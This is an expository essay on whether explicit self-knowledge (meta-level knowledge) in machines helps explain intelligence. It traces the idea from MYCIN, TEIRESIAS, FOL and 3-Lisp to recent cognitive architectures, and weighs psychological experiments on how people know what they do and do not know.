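# Does Explicit Self-Knowledge in Machines Help Explain Intelligence?

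## The question, and the difference between object level and meta level

Meta-knowledge is knowledge about one's own knowledge, such as how far it extends, where it came from, how reliable it is and what form it takes. It became a topic in artificial intelligence in the 1970s, when programmers began writing programs that contained descriptions of their own rules and data. By then, psychologists were studying a similar ability in people. Researchers still disagree about how much the two have in common, and whether a machine could be intelligent without meta-knowledge.

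Avron Barr, an AI researcher at Stanford University, used two everyday cases to illustrate the ability. In the first, a name is on the tip of your tongue, and you are sure you know it but cannot recall it. In the second, someone asks for the phone number of the film actor Paul Newman. Most people can say at once that they do not know it, and they seem to answer too quickly to have searched through all the numbers they do know.

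The missing name and the actor's number are facts about the world, whereas it is a fact about you that you have the name somewhere in memory and never had the number. The object level is the part of a system's knowledge and reasoning that is about the world or the task, and the meta level is the part about the system's own knowledge and reasoning. The word "own" excludes a psychologist's knowledge of how other people forget, which is object-level because other people are part of the world. She uses meta-knowledge when she decides that she is likely to forget the number and should write it down.

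Davis and Buchanan (1977), in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, make much the same distinction for computer programs. A program's knowledge of medicine or investment is object-level, and its knowledge about that knowledge is meta-level. They wanted a program to have meta-level knowledge so that it could "know what it knows" and could examine its knowledge and direct its use, as well as apply it.

### Where the question came from

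Davis and Buchanan were working on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Some of these programs performed very well. Stanford's MYCIN chose antibiotics for serious infections, and Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five specialists from Stanford's faculty, some less senior doctors and a medical student prescribed for the same patients. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty and 30% for the student. Yu and colleagues admit that ten cases is a small sample, but the program was plainly competent.

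Early programs of this kind could not answer the question "How do you know that?", so a doctor who doubted their advice had little basis for judging it. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN project, in 1973 the program could only display the rule it was working on, through a command that one of its programmers had added for debugging. By 1975 Randall Davis had replaced this with two commands, WHY and HOW, which let the user follow the chain of reasoning up to its final goal or down its branches. The complaint is therefore fair for programs that came before this work, but less so for MYCIN as it stood in 1979. Even then MYCIN could not explain why a rule was true, because it had no knowledge of the mechanisms that linked the rule's conditions to its conclusion.

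The engineers' remedy was to give a program a description of its own rules and of how it used them, as Davis did in TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN. Barr's report, which Stanford issued in February 1979, argued that this remedy belonged together with what psychologists had found out about people's knowledge of their own memories. In *Meta-Knowledge and Cognition*, the conference version from the same year, Barr (1979) claimed that the concept of meta-level knowledge "captures intrinsic, commonplace properties of human cognition", and that these properties are central to understanding knowledge and intelligence. "Commonplace" extends the claim to anyone who gives up trying to recall a phone number, not just the occasional person who sits down to reflect on how they think.

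### Explicit and implicit knowledge

An observer can describe almost any well-behaved system as if it knew something about itself. Barr's thesis has little content unless some of that knowledge is explicit, meaning that the system represents it and can consult, reason with and change that representation. Implicit knowledge shows up in how a system behaves, but the system has no representation of it to consult.

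McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribes to a simple thermostat the beliefs that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about those beliefs, such as a belief that it believes the room is too hot. Its design does take some account of its own behavior, because it has a two-degree range in which it does not switch the heat on or off, and without that range it would keep switching. But the thermostat cannot access or revise this fact, so the knowledge is implicit.

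McCarthy's own house had an example of this problem. It was too hot upstairs, and the controller was trying to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. The controller had no knowledge that it was failing, so it could not report the fault or work around it. McCarthy thought a better system would keep track of whether its actions succeeded.

Logicians have sometimes avoided this problem by assuming that if an agent knows a fact, it also knows that it knows it. IEAI's *Thinking about Thinking*, an overview from an institute at the Technical University of Munich, attributes this principle to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The principle may be a reasonable idealization for some purposes, but a designer cannot rely on it, since McCarthy's thermostat has first-order beliefs and no beliefs about them.

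A program that reports its confidence is harder to classify as object level or meta level. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "cat, 82%". The number describes the program's own output and helps the user decide how far to trust the label. But suppose no part of the program reads the score back, checks whether labels with that score have been right 82% of the time, or does anything different when the score is low. Then only the user has explicit information about the program's reliability.

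The same classifier could also have a table of its past results for each kind of picture, which it reads before answering and updates whenever someone corrects it. If the table shows that it got half of the night-time photographs wrong, it requests a second picture before classifying another one. The table is explicit meta-knowledge, however crude it is, and would still be explicit if it were full of errors.

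The definition concerns what the system can do with a representation, whatever its format. A pattern of activity in a neural network would qualify if the rest of the network could read it, combine it with other information and alter it, although this is much harder to establish for a network than for a file of rules.

An explicit self-model also does not have to be complete. (A self-model is a representation of one's own body, abilities or mental processes that one can use to predict them.) In one respect it cannot be complete. McCarthy pointed out that if a program could always predict its next action in less time than the action takes, it could do something other than what it had predicted. He concluded that self-simulation is bound to be slow. A usable self-model therefore has to leave things out.

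### Metacognition, monitoring and control

Psychologists call this area metacognition, a term John Flavell introduced in the 1970s. It means monitoring and regulating one's own cognition. IEAI lists introspection, reflection, metamemory and meta-reasoning among the words that different authors use with overlapping meanings, and quotes a 1987 description of the field as a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage".

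Nelson and Narens (1990) brought some order to the subject in *Metamemory*. They took the terms "object level" and "meta level" from the mathematician David Hilbert and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had used "metamathematics" and "metalanguage" for talk about mathematics and about language. In their scheme, information flows between the levels in two directions. In monitoring, it flows up from the object level and updates the meta level's model of what is happening. In control, it flows down from the meta level and makes the object level start, continue or stop an action. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

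The meta level must have a model of the object level, but not the other way round. Two heads of department who tell each other about their departments do not have this relation, because neither is at a higher level than the other. A time traveller who can watch history but not change it is an example of monitoring without control.

A student revising for an exam shows the whole loop. She judges how well she knows an item, compares that with how well she wants to know it, and either keeps studying it or moves on. Her judgment can be badly wrong. In one of Nelson's experiments, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right in the test, but they recalled only 49% of the items. Weak motivation may be part of the reason, though Nelson and Narens say its role needs more study. They think self-monitoring matters despite such errors, because people act on their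 judgments even when those are wrong, so a theory of memory has to include them. They treat people's reports about their own minds the way a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions are worth measuring.

Evidence that people monitor their own memories is only a first step towards showing that they use explicit meta-knowledge. Nelson and Narens say that the meta level contains a "dynamic model" of the object level, and they cite a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to show that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process towards a goal. But a controller can embody a model in its wiring without being able to consult it. People may also monitor themselves by fairly simple means. According to *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the ease with which people process something often goes along with remembering it correctly,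 but in hurried reasoning it can make them feel right when they aren't. A mind that reacted to ease of processing would be monitoring itself, in a sense, without looking up any record of what it knows. The feeling that a name is on the tip of your tongue could work this way.

### Two claims

Two different claims are often made together here. The explanatory claim is that meta-level knowledge is part of how human cognition works. The necessity claim is that general intelligence is impossible without an explicit self-model. Barr's sentence commits him to the explanatory claim. He may also be hinting at the necessity claim when he adds that these properties are central to understanding intelligence, but a property can be central to understanding the intelligence we know about without being required for every possible kind.

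The explanatory claim could be true even if the necessity claim is false. People multiply using times tables they have learned, so those tables help explain how people multiply. But a machine can multiply without a table, by shifting and adding. Similarly, people might rely on explicit knowledge of their own memories, while a machine could reach the same general competence without such knowledge.

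Conversely, the necessity claim could be true while the explanatory claim is false of the everyday remembering and reasoning that Barr had in mind. People are generally intelligent, so if general intelligence requires an explicit self-model, they must have one. It does not follow that they use it in the way Barr proposed. Someone might draw on an explicit picture of their own abilities when choosing a career, and still know that they lack Paul Newman's number simply because nothing about it seems familiar.

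Engineers can also want self-knowledge in a program without holding either view. Scott, Clancey and colleagues say in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept a program if it can explain its actions, and that a consultation program need not be a psychological model. TEIRESIAS could be excellent engineering even if we learned nothing about people from it.

McCarthy came closer to the necessity claim than Barr did. He wrote that programs will need beliefs about beliefs if they are to reason about what knowledge they lack and where to get it. This is conditional, so a defender of the necessity claim must also show that a generally intelligent system has to reason about what knowledge it lacks. Perhaps it could instead get by on well-tuned habits of asking and checking.

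Whether that step holds depends partly on what "general intelligence" means. McCarthy used the phrase without defining it exactly, and no definition has won general agreement since. A workable one is the ability to succeed about as well as a capable human at a wide range of tasks in a wide range of surroundings, including tasks that neither the system's designers nor its training specifically prepared it for. Success means results in the world. If the list of tasks included "describe your own reasoning accurately", the necessity claim would be close to true by definition. Tasks in which self-knowledge might help, such as deciding whether a load is too heavy to lift, belong on the list if success is judged by what happens to the load. Davis and Buchanan note that the definition of intelligence includes the appropriate use of information. That seems right, and it leaves open whether self-knowledge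 is necessary, since a system could use its information appropriately through implicit habits alone.

Whether self-knowledge would make a machine conscious is a separate question, and neither claim depends on the answer. A classifier can keep and correct a table of its own mistakes whether or not it has experiences. McCarthy listed introspection and consciousness separately in his glossary of mental qualities, and his examples of introspection are simple. He noted, for instance, that an operating system will often compute a checksum of itself every few minutes to make sure that no fault has altered it.

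## How machines have been given explicit knowledge of themselves

Randall Davis finished TEIRESIAS in 1976 to help specialists who were adding medical knowledge to MYCIN. When a specialist disagreed with one of MYCIN's conclusions, TEIRESIAS helped them trace the error to a wrong or missing rule, then correct or add the rule. To do this, it used information about rules, held in four forms: schemata, function templates, rule models and meta-rules.

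### Four descriptions of one set of rules

A schema describes a type of data that the program uses. The published examples are about the stock market because Davis and Buchanan replaced MYCIN's medical terms with investment ones. Their schema for a stock lists what the program must record, such as the markets it trades on and its risk class, and which other lists to update when someone adds a new stock. In one session, an expert typed a rule recommending Georgia-Pacific, a company the program had no record of. TEIRESIAS retrieved the schema and prompted the expert to fill in each blank. The expert gave the risk class as "AMEX", which is a stock exchange, so TEIRESIAS rejected the answer and prompted again. Without the schema, a programmer would have had to remember these requirements or find them in comments in the code.

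Function templates are much smaller. MYCIN's rules were written in the programming language Lisp, and a typical condition was (SAME OBJCT TIMESCALE LONG-TERM), which means that the time scale of the investment is long-term. The template for SAME gives the order of its arguments as object, attribute, value. A program can use this template to work out that the condition is about TIMESCALE, so it can read the rule as well as run it.

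TEIRESIAS used the templates to break down all the rules and compute rule models, which are statistical summaries of what the rules on a subject usually contain. One model covered six rules for choosing an area of investment. In those rules, the client's tax bracket and attention to market trends tended to appear with the client's investment experience. When Davis entered a new rule that had the first two but left out experience, TEIRESIAS printed "I hate to criticize, Randy, but did you know", followed by the pattern, and offered to write the missing clause. It recomputed the relevant models whenever the rules changed. But a rule model records what is usual, so TEIRESIAS would criticize a sound but unusual rule in the same way as a careless one.

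Meta-rules are rules about which other rules to try first, or not to try at all.

Barr distinguished syntactic meta-knowledge, which is about the form in which a system holds its knowledge, from semantic meta-knowledge, which is about the content. Under this division, schemata and templates are syntactic, while rule models and meta-rules are semantic. Knowing that you lack Paul Newman's phone number is also semantic, because it is about what you know rather than how your memory would encode the number.

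### A meta-rule at work

MYCIN worked backward from a question. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about an organism's identity and tried them one after another. If it had not yet established whether a rule's condition was true, it treated that as a new question and retrieved the rules for answering it. Most rules gave only partial support to their conclusions, so MYCIN normally went through the whole list to collect all the evidence.

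One of the four meta-rules that Davis and Buchanan print for MYCIN applies to pelvic abscesses. Some of MYCIN's rules mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and others mention gram-positive rods, another group of bacteria. If the infection is a pelvic abscess, the meta-rule gives "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.4 out of 1, for using the Enterobacteriaceae rules first.

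Suppose that a patient has a pelvic abscess and that MYCIN has five rules for identifying the organism. Rules A and D mention gram-positive rods, B and E mention Enterobacteriaceae, and C mentions neither. *Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) sets out in detail the procedure MYCIN would follow. MYCIN retrieves the list A, B, C, D, E. Before trying any of these rules, it checks for meta-rules on the same question and finds the one about abscesses. It tests the condition about the patient like any medical condition. For the other two conditions, it reads the code of the five rules, using the templates to find the relevant part of each clause, and puts B and E in one set and A and D in another. The meta-rule then concludes that the rules in the first set should all come before those in the second. MYCIN adds any orderings that follow from those it already has (if X goes before Y and Y before Z, then X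 goes before Z) and sorts the list. B and E now come before A and D, and C can go anywhere. MYCIN then starts on the medical rules.

This meta-rule reorders the list and deletes nothing. Davis had the program delete a rule only if a meta-rule concluded with certainty that it would be useless. Another of the four does that to rules that identify an organism by comparing it with one from an earlier culture. (Davis and Buchanan's text applies this meta-rule to cultures from sterile sites and their printout applies it to cultures from non-sterile ones, so one of the two must be a slip.)

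Adding the advice to the medical rules as an extra condition could make the program miss diagnoses, as Davis explains with the case of a ten-year-old who has sudden abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. The cause could be acute intermittent porphyria, but this metabolic disorder is rare in children and takes a lot of work to diagnose, so a sensible doctor checks for appendicitis first. If the rule for porphyria had the condition "the patient is not a child", the program could never find the disease in a child. The meta-rule is about when the rule is worth trying, so the rule itself stays valid for patients of any age.

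A programmer could also get the right order by giving some rules priority 6 and others priority 5. The program would behave the same way, but the reason for the numbers would be implicit, known only to the programmer. A meta-rule makes the reason explicit, so TEIRESIAS could explain how it had decided what to do as well as what it had done, and a programmer could change the strategy by editing one rule.

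There is hardly any evidence that meta-rules improved MYCIN. Davis wrote only about a dozen, and says that they had "the character of a solution looking for a problem", because MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule. In such a program, changing the order of the rules mostly affects which line of reasoning the doctor sees first. Meta-rules should matter more when there are too many rules to try, though running them also takes time. Later researchers formalized that trade-off as the value of computation. The program also allowed meta-rules about meta-rules, to any number of levels, but Davis found no examples in MYCIN's domain and admits that he did not look very hard.

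### Systems that describe themselves in their own language

Davis used the same inference engine for meta-rules as for medical rules. TEIRESIAS was less uniform elsewhere, since the schemata had their own special language and interpreter. Barr was interested in what he called meta-embedding, where all the meta-level structures have the same form as the system's other knowledge and the same process interprets them.

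Meta-embedding lets a system reason about itself in the same way as it reasons about everything else. If special code reads a table of past errors, the system can use the table only in the ways the programmer thought of. A system that treats the errors as ordinary facts can draw conclusions from them, explain those conclusions, and combine the errors with facts about the world. It might find, for example, that they all date from the week when its camera was dirty. It can also reason about whether the facts about itself are correct.

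Barr's main examples were FOL and an early scheme of Brian Smith's. Richard Weyhrauch developed FOL at Stanford as a program for building and checking formal proofs. Its user could set up many theories, each with its own language and axioms, and one of these, META, was about the others. Suppose a theory of arithmetic contains the equation 2x + 4 = 10. FOL could derive x = 3 in a series of small steps within arithmetic. Alternatively, if META contained a general theorem about how to solve equations of this form, FOL could apply the theorem to the equation, treating the equation as a string of symbols, and bring the answer back into arithmetic as an established fact. A rule called a reflection principle allows this move between the two theories. META is itself a theory of the kind it describes, so FOL could reason about META in the same way.

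Smith's idea began as an exercise in the summer of 1976, which he spent at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd were developing KRL there, a language for representing knowledge, and Smith tried to learn it by writing a description of KRL in KRL. He gave that up but kept the idea of a system that runs according to a description of itself. The version Barr discussed in 1979 had layers of description, with higher layers describing the ones below. Smith (1982) presented a complete working version for a programming language, 3-Lisp, in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*.

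Smith required three things of a reflective system. At any point in a computation, the program must be able to obtain a full description of the computation's state. It must be able to change that description and continue from the changed version. It must also be able to describe and change the procedures that do this in the same way, to any depth. The second requirement separates reflection from documentation, because editing even a perfect manual does not change what the program does.

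Lisp programs run on a processor, which is also a program. In 3-Lisp that processor is written in 3-Lisp and runs on another processor, which runs on another, and so on in an infinite tower. Unlike an ordinary procedure, a reflective procedure runs one level above the program that calls it, as part of that program's processor. It receives the expression that the processor was working on, the environment (the current values of the variables) and the continuation (what remains to be done with the result). It can inspect and alter these, then restart the program. A procedure called QUIT, for example, discards the continuation, which abandons everything that was still waiting for a result.

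Smith showed that a finite machine can behave as if it had every level of the infinite tower. 3-Lisp is also consistent with McCarthy's argument that no program can always predict its next action faster than it acts, because a reflective procedure gets a description of the point the program below it has reached while that program waits.

Smith stresses that this kind of self-knowledge is always relative to a theory. The designer has to develop a theory of how the language works and write it into the system, and the system's description of itself can be no better than that theory. Smith had 3-Lisp running within a few weeks, but needed the rest of the year to explain in English why it was the way it was. Some of its organizing principles, such as the account of what its symbols stand for, were at first only implicit in the code. So even a program built to be explicit about itself can embody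 much that it doesn't represent.

### Self-knowledge in working memory

More recent work on machine self-knowledge often uses cognitive architectures, which specify the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memories and basic cycle of operation. Researchers then add knowledge for a particular task. The Common Model of Cognition summarizes what several well-known architectures agree on. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) ask how a mind that follows this model should come to reason about itself.

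One approach adds special modules on top of cognition to monitor it, reason about it and intervene in it. Laird and colleagues give the architectures MIDCA and Clarion as examples, and trace the approach to Nelson and Narens's two-level scheme. In this design, reasoning and metareasoning run side by side but stay separate. Philosophers and psychologists similarly dispute whether people have a dedicated faculty for monitoring themselves.

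Laird and colleagues prefer to explain metacognition without the extra modules. In the Common Model, working memory holds the agent's current situation and goals. On each cycle, procedural memory, which contains the agent's knowledge of how to act, selects a single action that changes working memory. The action might be a step of reasoning, or a request to another module to move an arm or search for a stored fact, with the result returned to working memory. Reasoning is a series of such steps. If working memory contains an item about the agent, such as a note that a memory search has failed, the same cycle can respond to it. On this view, metacognition differs from other reasoning only in its subject.

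Working memory in the original model held only goals and the state of the task, so the agent had almost nothing about itself to reason over. The proposal adds three things:

- **Process-state buffers.** Each module reports on its own operation to working memory. The report might be that a search failed, that confidence in a result is low, or that an answer seems to be in memory but has not come back (the feeling of knowing).
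- **Episodic memory.** The agent can recall a sequence of its past situations and go back over what it did.
- **Hypothetical states.** The agent can represent past or future situations in such a way that its normal knowledge applies to them, but with a mark that stops it from confusing them with the present.

The authors' example of the first two uses is the word game Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word. The agent searches its memory for a word that fits the clues and gets "tripe", and the buffer indicates that this is an uncommon word. The agent then tries to recall an occasion when "tripe" was the answer. It fails, perhaps because it has played hundreds of games, but the buffer now indicates that the word is very familiar. The agent reasons that such an uncommon word is probably familiar because it has been a Wordle answer before, so it discards the word and looks for another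 guess. It reaches this conclusion about a past puzzle partly from two premises about how its own memory responded. Because those premises are in working memory, the agent can combine them with what it knows about the game.

Soar, an architecture that Laird helped to create, already has much of this machinery. It starts metareasoning when its procedural memory cannot select an action, which is called an impasse. Suppose an agent playing chess has used up its memorized openings and has several possible moves but no reason to prefer one. Soar creates a substate, a structure in working memory that includes a description of why the agent is stuck. Within the substate, the agent tries each move on a separate copy of the position and compares the results. Choosing a move ends the impasse, and normal play continues.

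Most of the reasoning in that substate is about chess. Laird and colleagues count it as metareasoning because it starts from a representation of the agent's own failure to choose. An ordinary chess program that searched through moves on every turn could choose the same move without representing any such failure. The example therefore shows how an explicit meta level can help with a decision, but not whether one is necessary.

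Self-knowledge plays a larger role in their third example. A one-armed robot has to put leftovers in a refrigerator, and it opens and closes the door for every item. Its instructor tells it to improve. The robot recalls the whole episode and finds that it keeps returning to the same situation, because it closes the door and then immediately opens it again. It imagines having just put away one item with more still to come, and learns not to close the door in such cases. The next time, it leaves the door open without reasoning about itself. Similarly, a Soar agent that has learned from an impasse can act without reaching it again. In both cases, explicit reasoning about oneself is a stage in acquiring a skill, and a skilled agent may show little sign of it.

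This proposal differs most from the older systems in how much of itself an agent can access. TEIRESIAS read the code of MYCIN's rules, and a 3-Lisp program can inspect its entire state. Laird and colleagues do not let an agent look inside its long-term memories, so it cannot read its own rules. It learns about itself from what appears in working memory, including observations of its own behavior and what people tell it. They give up complete self-knowledge for faster processing and a better fit with what neuroscientists think memory is like. They argue for the design and illustrate it, but do not report any test of whether agents with the extensions perform better.

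### What the designs did not supply

Barr noted in 1979 that neither FOL nor Smith's scheme yet specified how a system would use its knowledge of itself. Both provided a place to store that knowledge and a way to reason with it, but left users to decide when to consult it and for what purpose.

3-Lisp did not fill this gap, as its designers readily admitted. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, describe Smith's subject as programs that have knowledge of their own text and the context in which they run. That is a lot of information, but very little of it would help a program that is stuck. Smith and des Rivières (1983), in *3-LISP Reference Manual*, list the shortcomings. To find out what general method it is using, a program has to sift through "a myriad inconsequential matters of spelling and syntactic form". It gets no account of its goal at the time it began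 to reflect. And because 3-Lisp cannot assert that anything is true, they call it "utterly inadequate" as a formal model of reflective thinking. In Barr's terms, 3-Lisp has almost unlimited syntactic meta-knowledge and almost no semantic meta-knowledge. A 3-Lisp program could describe completely how it stores phone numbers, but a programmer would still have to write the code that recognizes that Paul Newman's number is not among them.

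The 2025 proposal leaves a similar gap. Laird and colleagues say they do not specify in detail the large body of learned knowledge an agent would need to use the new information as people do. For example, their Wordle player must already know that an uncommon word that feels familiar has probably been an answer.

In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed other architectures that try to use self-knowledge. They searched 16 databases, which returned 5,689 records, and ended up with 101 relevant reports. They looked for systems that record their own internal processes over time, can inspect that record, and use it to perform better. In one of their examples, a household robot plans to hang out the laundry because the forecast is sunny. If the forecast changes to rain, a record of its planning lets the robot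 find the decisions that depended on sunshine and leave the others unchanged.

Nolte and colleagues found 36 such architectures. The architectures' records range from step-by-step symbolic traces of reasoning to numerical measures of arousal. The systems use these records to diagnose errors, repair themselves and decide what to learn next. Nolte and colleagues think the approach shows promise for adaptability, explanation and overall performance. The count of 36 leaves out systems that model only their present state, so it understates how many machines have some explicit self-knowledge.

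According to the review, many designers took ideas directly from human psychology and ignored earlier architectures, so they kept reinventing the same techniques. Researchers have also paid more attention to the algorithms than to the records those algorithms work on. Nolte and colleagues found no shared standards or common benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether a detailed record of a system's own reasoning is more useful than a crude one, or which tasks it helps with.

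## Whether knowing what one knows takes meta-level knowledge

Many of those designers took their ideas from psychology. Barr had also reasoned in the other direction, from how quickly people recognize their own ignorance to what their memories must contain. His argument for the explanatory claim has four steps:

1. People know quickly and reliably what they do and do not know.
2. They know it too quickly to have searched their memories and found nothing.
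3. So human memory must include knowledge about its own contents.
4. This ability is commonplace, so it is basic to human cognition.

### How quickly people know that they don't know

In 1976 the psychologists Kolers and Palef asked people whether they had ever visited various cities, and timed the answers. People said no fastest for cities in Asia, more slowly for cities in Europe and most slowly for cities in North America. So people recognize some gaps in their experience sooner than others.

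Answering "don't know" to a question of fact can take much longer than the instant answer about Paul Newman's phone number, even allowing for the time it takes to read the question. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, "don't know" was the quickest response, at 11.4 seconds on average. Participants took 17.8 seconds to answer correctly and 18.1 seconds to say they didn't remember.

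As for reliability, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, had 32 students judge 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false". The rest could also say they were not 100% sure. If people have a stable awareness of what they don't know, this extra option should make them more consistent, because they can choose it both times. It did for general knowledge, where consistency was 90% with the option and 82% without it, after adjusting for the number of possible answers. It made no difference for statements about the students' own lives, or about whether something belongs to a category such as fruit. So Barr's first premise is roughly right about facts, including phone numbers, but it may not extend much further.

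### Why a failed search can be fast

If people answered Kolers and Palef's questions by going through every city they had ever visited, a "no" would take as long for Osaka as for Cleveland, because either way they would have to reach the end of the list. The reaction times rule out that kind of search. If it is the only kind, Barr's second premise is correct.

But a search can be better organized. *Have you been to Paris?* (1979) reports two experiments on such questions. In one, people answered from their own travels. In the other, they memorized a set of places and imagined having been there. The answers about real travel fitted a search that checks countries before cities. Someone who has never been to Japan can reject Osaka at the first step, whereas an American has to look further before rejecting Cleveland. Such a search could produce the order that Kolers and Palef found, even if it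 used no knowledge about memory.

Memory may also work by resemblance rather than by searching a list. In many models of the brain, a cue directly activates the memories that resemble it, so a cue that resembles nothing in memory produces a weak response.

A search that can stop early needs some way to decide when to stop. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper that applies theories of metacognition to language models, describes a model of how people might do this. In this model, people trying to recall something gather evidence about how strong the memory is, and at each moment they either continue or give up. They recall strong memories quickly, give up on very weak ones soon, and take longer to give up on those of middling strength. In a test of the model, experimenters measured the strength of each memory beforehand. People searched longer before giving up on items they were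 more likely to recall, and when they could choose between two items, they tried the stronger one first. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) had similarly found in two experiments that people searched longer before giving up when they had a stronger feeling of knowing.

A search can fail quickly, so Barr's second premise is false as a general claim. On this model, though, the searcher monitors the search, so there is still a meta level. It has to contain a running estimate of how the search is going instead of a record of what is in memory.

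### A directory of what is in memory

Barr's third premise needs something closer to a record. In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), the psychologist Asher Koriat compares this idea to the directory of a computer disk, which lists file names so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. People may likewise consult a directory of their memories first and search for a memory only if the directory lists it. Joseph Hart, who pioneered research on the feeling of knowing in the 1960s, proposed an internal monitor that would work this way. Such a monitor would explain how you can be sure that you know a name but be unable to recall it, because the directory can work while retrieval is blocked.

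It is less clear how a directory would show people what they don't know. If it lists only what is in memory, people learn that Newman's number is missing through another failed search, though of a shorter list. The directory might also list some things that aren't in memory, but it couldn't list them all, since there is no end to what a person doesn't know.

In 1981, Glucksberg and McCloskey tested whether people recognize their ignorance by looking up a stored record of it. They taught people facts such as "Bill has a rifle", and for some other objects told them explicitly that it was unknown whether Bill had one. Then they asked whether Bill had a pencil. People said "don't know" faster if they had been told nothing about Bill and a pencil than if they had been told that the matter was unknown. If they relied on stored records of their ignorance, having such a record should have made them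 faster.

To explain this, Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people answer in two stages. They first look for anything relevant, and if they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. If they find something, they have to evaluate it, which takes time even if the answer is still "don't know". The sentence "it is unknown whether Bill has a pencil" connects Bill with pencils, so it triggers the second stage. The same happens with general knowledge. People quickly said they didn't know whether the advice columnist Ann Landers had a law degree, but took longer over a journalism degree, since they knew she wrote for newspapers.

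Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this to stories in six experiments. In some conditions, readers said "don't know" faster about something the story had never mentioned than about something it had said was unknown. How quickly they answered questions about unmentioned things depended on how familiar the question was.

These results are strong evidence that the quick "don't know" doesn't come from a list of known gaps, but they don't show that people keep no such records. Participants must have been able to use the sentence about Bill's pencil in some way, or they could not have learned it, and many of us could name a subject we know we never studied. The sentence only approximates a record of one's own ignorance, though, because it is about what the experimenter left open rather than the participant's own memory. Neither experiment rules out a directory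 of what is in memory.

### Feelings inferred from cues

On the rival account, people infer whether they know something by using cues, such as how familiar the question seems, and have no directory to consult.

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992), people had to decide very quickly whether to retrieve the answer to an arithmetic problem such as 17 × 23 from memory or calculate it. They tended to choose retrieval when they had already seen one or both of the numbers in the same positions in other problems. But seeing 17 and 23 in other problems doesn't put the answer to 17 × 23 in memory, so a reliable directory of memory would not have listed it. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing is not just early retrieval of the answer.

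Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found that recall and the feeling of knowing could change separately. People learned pairs of words and later had to recall the second word (the target) when they saw the first (the cue). If they had produced the target themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better but had no stronger feeling of knowing. If they had earlier rated how pleasant the cue was, they had a stronger feeling of knowing but recalled no more. In a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, however, exposure to the target also strengthened the feeling, so the separation was not complete.

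Koriat's cue is accessibility, meaning how much comes to mind when someone tries to remember, and how easily. On this view, it doesn't matter whether what comes to mind is correct, because people often can't tell. Earlier experiments had not tested this properly. In one by Blake in 1973, people memorized three letters, and the percentage of positive feelings of knowing rose from 32% when they recalled none correctly to 73% when they recalled two. But Blake made everyone report three letters and counted only the correct ones, so the result shows a link between feeling that one knows and actually knowing, which is what needs explaining.

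Koriat therefore let people report as many or as few letters as they liked. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second per string. After each string, they named the colors of words for 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing it. Then they reported whatever letters they could. They got a point for each correct letter but nothing for that string if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 their chance of picking out the string from among eight, and then tried to pick it out.

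The average rating was 17.9 when students reported no letters, 40.1 when they reported two and 87.6 when they reported four. For a given number of correct letters, ratings rose with the number of wrong ones in 19 out of 20 comparisons. But more wrong letters went with worse recognition in 15 out of 19 comparisons. Twice, a student reported the whole previous string by mistake, so all four letters were wrong, and these two ratings averaged 90. A monitor that could detect the right string in memory should not have given a high rating on the basis of the wrong one.

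Within each student's results, higher ratings still tended to go with correct recognition, with an average correlation of 0.55 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Koriat attributes this mostly to the accuracy of memory, since 88.8% of all the letters reported were correct. Most of what comes to mind about something you have learned is right, so the amount that comes to mind is a good guide to whether you know it.

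If the feeling of knowing comes from what a question brings to mind, it should mislead people when wrong answers come to mind, as when many people think of Sydney as the capital of Australia. Koriat (1995) tested this with general-knowledge questions. The feeling predicted whether people would recognize the right answer on questions that tended to elicit correct answers, but the correlation was zero or negative on questions that tended to elicit wrong ones. He concluded that people have no privileged access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve from them.

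It is less settled whether the accuracy of the fragments has its own influence on the feeling of knowing. *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier results as inconsistent. Koriat himself allows that correct fragments come to mind more easily than wrong ones, and that people may notice the difference. But the general approach is widely accepted. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review, reports that the prominent theories all treat the feeling of knowing as an inference from fragments of the answer, the familiarity of the question, or both.

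*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) brings back part of the directory. It proposes that the brain may represent each memory twice, with a key used to find it and a value that holds its content. To retrieve something, the brain compares a cue *q* with every key *k*ᵢ and gives each memory a weight *w*ᵢ that is larger the better the match. It then returns the weighted sum of the values, Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. Because the comparison comes first, a good match could indicate that the answer is in memory before any of it is retrieved. The theory also fits the evidence that familiar cues mislead people, since a familiar question might match many keys without matching the right one. However, it doesn't easily explain Koriat's fragments, unless they come from a partial retrieval of the values.

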